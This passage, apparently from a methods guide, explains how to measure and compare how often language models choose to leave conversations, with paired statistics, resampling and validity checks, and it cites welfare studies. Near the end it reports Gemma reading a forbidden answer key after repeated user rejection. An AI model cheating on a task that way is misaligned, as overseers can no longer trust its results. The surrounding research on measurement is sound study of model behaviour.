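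A second check, which tells the model to stay, catches models that leave whatever they are told. For example, a model that always picks the first option would pass the check that tells it to leave if the leave option were listed first, but it would fail this one. Researchers should therefore run both checks with the options in each order. A model that passes can use the exit on request, but it might not do so whenever it preferred to leave.

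### When two models change places

Suppose a crossed experiment gives the following invented rates for two models:

| | Bail tool | Bail prompt | Bail string | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2% | 10% | 4% | 5.3% |
| Model Y | 5% | 6% | 5% | 5.3% |
| X minus Y | −3 points | +4 points | −1 point | 0 |

Model X bails less often than model Y with the bail tool and the bail string, but more often with the bail prompt, and their averages are equal. Before interpreting these differences, researchers should correct each rate for false and missed bails, which can also reverse a ranking. They can use the Rogan–Gladen formula where they know the error rates. They should then check that the gaps are larger than chance would produce.

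#### Pairing by prompt

Both models received the same prompts, so the best way to compare them is to subtract Y's rate from X's on each prompt and average the differences. Prompts range from those that make almost any model leave to those that make hardly any leave, and subtracting prompt by prompt removes much of this variation.

Dhoot and colleagues used McNemar's test for some of their gambling tasks, in which each model gave one answer per item. This paired test excludes items on which both models gave the same kind of answer and checks whether the rest favour one model. If only model X left on 30 prompts and only model Y left on 10, the imbalance would be unlikely to arise by chance. With ten outputs per prompt, researchers can use the average difference between the models instead.

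#### Resampling prompts

The interval around that difference has to reflect the fact that repeated outputs for one prompt aren't independent. With $P$ prompts, $k$ outputs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between outputs for the same prompt, the outputs contain as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Pk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 16,300 BailBench outputs are worth only about 2,960. Taking two outputs per prompt instead of ten would reduce this to about 2,170, so researchers could save 80% of the cost and lose only 27% of the information. They could spend the savings on more wordings, or better still on more prompts.

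The bootstrap, the resampling procedure suggested earlier for corrected rates, handles this without an estimate of $\rho$. Here each round draws 1,630 prompts from the original 1,630, allowing repeats, keeps all of both models' outputs for each prompt drawn, and recalculates the difference between the models.

The choice matters for the one-point gap between X and Y with the string. The table uses assumed values of 0.5 for both $\rho$ and the correlation between the two models' rates across prompts.

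| How the interval treats the data | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| Every output is independent | 0.6 to 1.4 points |
| Outputs are grouped by prompt, but the models are not paired | −0.1 to 2.1 points |
| Outputs are grouped by prompt, and the models are paired | 0.3 to 1.7 points |

The first interval is too narrow because it counts repeated outputs as new evidence. The second is wider than necessary because it doesn't account for both models receiving the same prompts. The third suggests that the gap is real but could be quite small.

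Resampling prompts still gives intervals that are too narrow for claims about new kinds of situation. BailBench has ten prompts in each of its 163 categories, and a model that leaves on one prompt about insurance fraud may well leave on the others, so researchers making such claims should resample whole categories. Mehta's bootstrap resampled individual conversations, although several came from the same script. Resampling scripts would match his design better, but only four scripts were about verbal abuse, which is too few for any bootstrap to give a reliable interval for that category.

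Testing three versions of the bail prompt can show that a result depends on wording, but not how it varies across all reasonable wordings. The lowest and highest rates are therefore more informative to report than a narrow interval around their average.

#### Separating model and method

Researchers can divide each rate into four parts:

$$r_{mk}=\mu+a_m+b_k+c_{mk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the effect of the model and $b_k$ is the effect of the exit. The remaining part, $c_{mk}$, is the interaction, which is how far a particular model departs from what its own average and the exit's average would predict. For X and Y, in percentage points:

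| | Bail tool | Bail prompt | Bail string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Effect of the exit | −1.8 | +2.7 | −0.8 |
| Effect of the model, X or Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction for X | −1.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Interaction for Y | +1.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |

The two models behave differently even though the model effect is zero. The difference is entirely in the interaction between model and exit, so averaging over exits removes it.

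Some interactions appear on one scale but not another. Suppose one model leaves 1% of the time with the tool and 10% with the bail prompt, and another leaves 2% and 20% of the time. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 10, but the second model leaves twice as often as the first with either exit, so there is no interaction in the ratios. X and Y change places in the ranking, and no change of scale can remove that interaction.

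#### What the result supports

The results support the claim that, on these prompts, X leaves less often than Y with the tool and the string and more often with the bail prompt. X's rate also depends more on the exit, since it varies by 8 points while Y's varies by 1. The results don't show that either model is generally more willing to leave, or that they are equally willing.

Counting the methods doesn't settle the question either. Y leaves more often with two of the three, the tool and the string, but these are hardly independent because they have almost the same wording and both appear in the system prompt. The average depends just as much on which methods the researchers included. If they replaced the string with a second bail prompt that gave the same rates as the first, X would average 7.3% and Y 5.7%.

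If the purpose of the experiment favours one exit, the rate for that exit is the one to use. For example, a developer who plans to ship a tool should care about the tool rates, and X would leave less often with the tool. Otherwise, researchers can rank two models only if the order is the same for every exit they tested, and the ranking applies only to those exits and prompts.

### Whether the exits measure the same thing

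If different exits measure the same tendency to leave, they should agree on which conversations a model leaves. Psychologists call agreement between different measures of one trait convergent validity. Some agreement is easy to get, because a very harmful request may raise almost any measure of objection. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stricter test, in which different measures of one trait must agree more closely than measures of different traits do.

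For example, researchers could give a model one tool for leaving and another for flagging harmful requests, and measure both behaviours with inserted questions too. Suppose that, across prompts, leaving by tool correlates at 0.3 with leaving by question but at 0.6 with flagging by tool. The exits would then fail the test, because the results would depend more on the use of tools than on a wish to leave.

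Ensign and colleagues found that models left on different prompts when given different exits, which suggests that the exits agree only weakly. Researchers could also use the study's public outputs to compare bailing with refusal, a separate trait. If the prompts that lead a model to call the bail tool resemble those it refuses more than those that lead it to give the leave symbol, it would be hard to argue that the two exits measure the same thing.

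#### What models say and what they do

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared the stated preferences of Claude models with their behaviour. They first asked the models what they would like to talk about, using three phrasings with 100 requests for each, and identified the most common themes. They then let each model explore four virtual rooms of 20 letters each. One room held letters about the model's favourite themes, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

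The researchers changed which room held which theme from session to session, so that a habit of going to room 1 wouldn't be mistaken for an interest in its contents. Every model also got a tour before it chose where to go. In later sessions, some choices carried penalties or rewards.

The models' statements generally correlated with where they went, though the strength of the correlation varied by model and condition. Tagliabue and Dung argue that when several independent measures agree across many conditions, they most plausibly measure the same thing. They note that this assumes, among other things, that the choices reflect preferences rather than safeguards added by the developer or a tendency to please people.

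That requirement is harder to meet for exits on BailBench, because safety training could make a model both say that it dislikes harmful requests and leave them. The two measures might then agree without involving a preference in any stronger sense. Harmless but unpleasant conversations would give a better test. Researchers could ask a model in advance which of these it would leave, then give it a way to end them and check whether its choices matched its answers.

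The Center for AI Safety's work on wellbeing gives a figure for this kind of agreement. Williams notes that the models' ratings of individual conversations had an average correlation of 0.47 with their later choices between pairs of conversations, across 42 models. This is moderate agreement, but noise lowers any observed correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the correlations each measure would have with a repeat of itself. If both were 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.47 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.67. Comparisons between exits need the same correction.

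The Center for AI Safety also reports that its measures agree more in larger models. This could mean that larger models have more definite preferences, or that they answer more consistently, which would reduce the noise.

#### Several indicators with matched controls

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (October 2026) tested whether Gemma-3-27B became frustrated when users kept rejecting its answers. The paper used four kinds of conversation, with 12 scenarios each. Every scenario had a control with the same task and number of turns, but without the treatment meant to cause frustration. A judge model rated the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10.

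| Conversation | Treatment | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles, with every answer rejected | 5.83 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
| Ordinary requests, with every answer rejected | 4.58 | 0.33 | 4.25 |
| User who dismisses the model and changes the goal | 3.17 | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| User in crisis, with no rejection | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

Gemma scored 3.08 on the puzzles even when nobody rejected its answers, so rejection caused a larger increase on ordinary requests, despite only four rejections there and seven with the puzzles. Without the controls, the puzzles would look most frustrating. A bail experiment could use the same design to separate the effect of an abusive user from that of the task.

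The analysis was also paired. If rejection made no difference, each scenario would be as likely to show a fall as an equally large rise. On ordinary requests, frustration rose in all 12 scenarios. The chance that all 12 would go the same way, whether up or down, is

$$\frac{2}{2^{12}}\approx0.0005$$

or about 0.002 after correcting for the four kinds of conversation. This is strong evidence from only 12 scenarios, because each served as its own comparison.

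The other indicators were readings of a "welfare" direction in the model's activations, probes for emotions, a questionnaire about negative feelings, and the model's ability to correct errors. All the measures shown for the four conversations moved towards distress, but which conversation had the largest effect depended on the measure. Relative to the matched controls, the judge's score and the frustration probe rose most on ordinary requests, the questionnaire score with the dismissive user, and the desperation probe with the user in crisis. After a neutral final message, the questionnaire still showed distress, while the judge's score had returned to nearly zero.

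*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* interprets this as a family of related states, and reports the indicators separately instead of combining them into one score. That seems right, since an average would hide the disagreement. The test was less strict than Campbell and Fiske's because it checked only whether the indicators moved together, not whether they agreed more closely with each other than with measures of something else. A general shift towards negative language could account for some of the agreement.

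Pooling different behaviours into one rate can mislead. In a further experiment, Gemma misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. The possible misbehaviours included quitting, which is close to bailing, but nearly all of the increase came from reading a forbidden answer key. Rejection apparently did little to make Gemma quit, which a reader could not tell from the pooled rate alone.

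### What to report with a bail rate

A bail rate is much easier to interpret and compare if researchers also report:

- the exit, its exact wording and any rules about when to use it;
- separate results for each order of the options;
- the source of the prompts and of the earlier replies;
- the unit of counting, with the numbers of bails, decisions to stay and unreadable outputs;
- the false-positive rate on harmless prompts, for each model and exit;
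- how often the model left when told to leave and stayed when told to stay;
- the number of prompts, the number of outputs per prompt, the sampling settings and how the intervals treat repeated outputs;
- the uncorrected rate for each exit, alongside any average or corrected rate.
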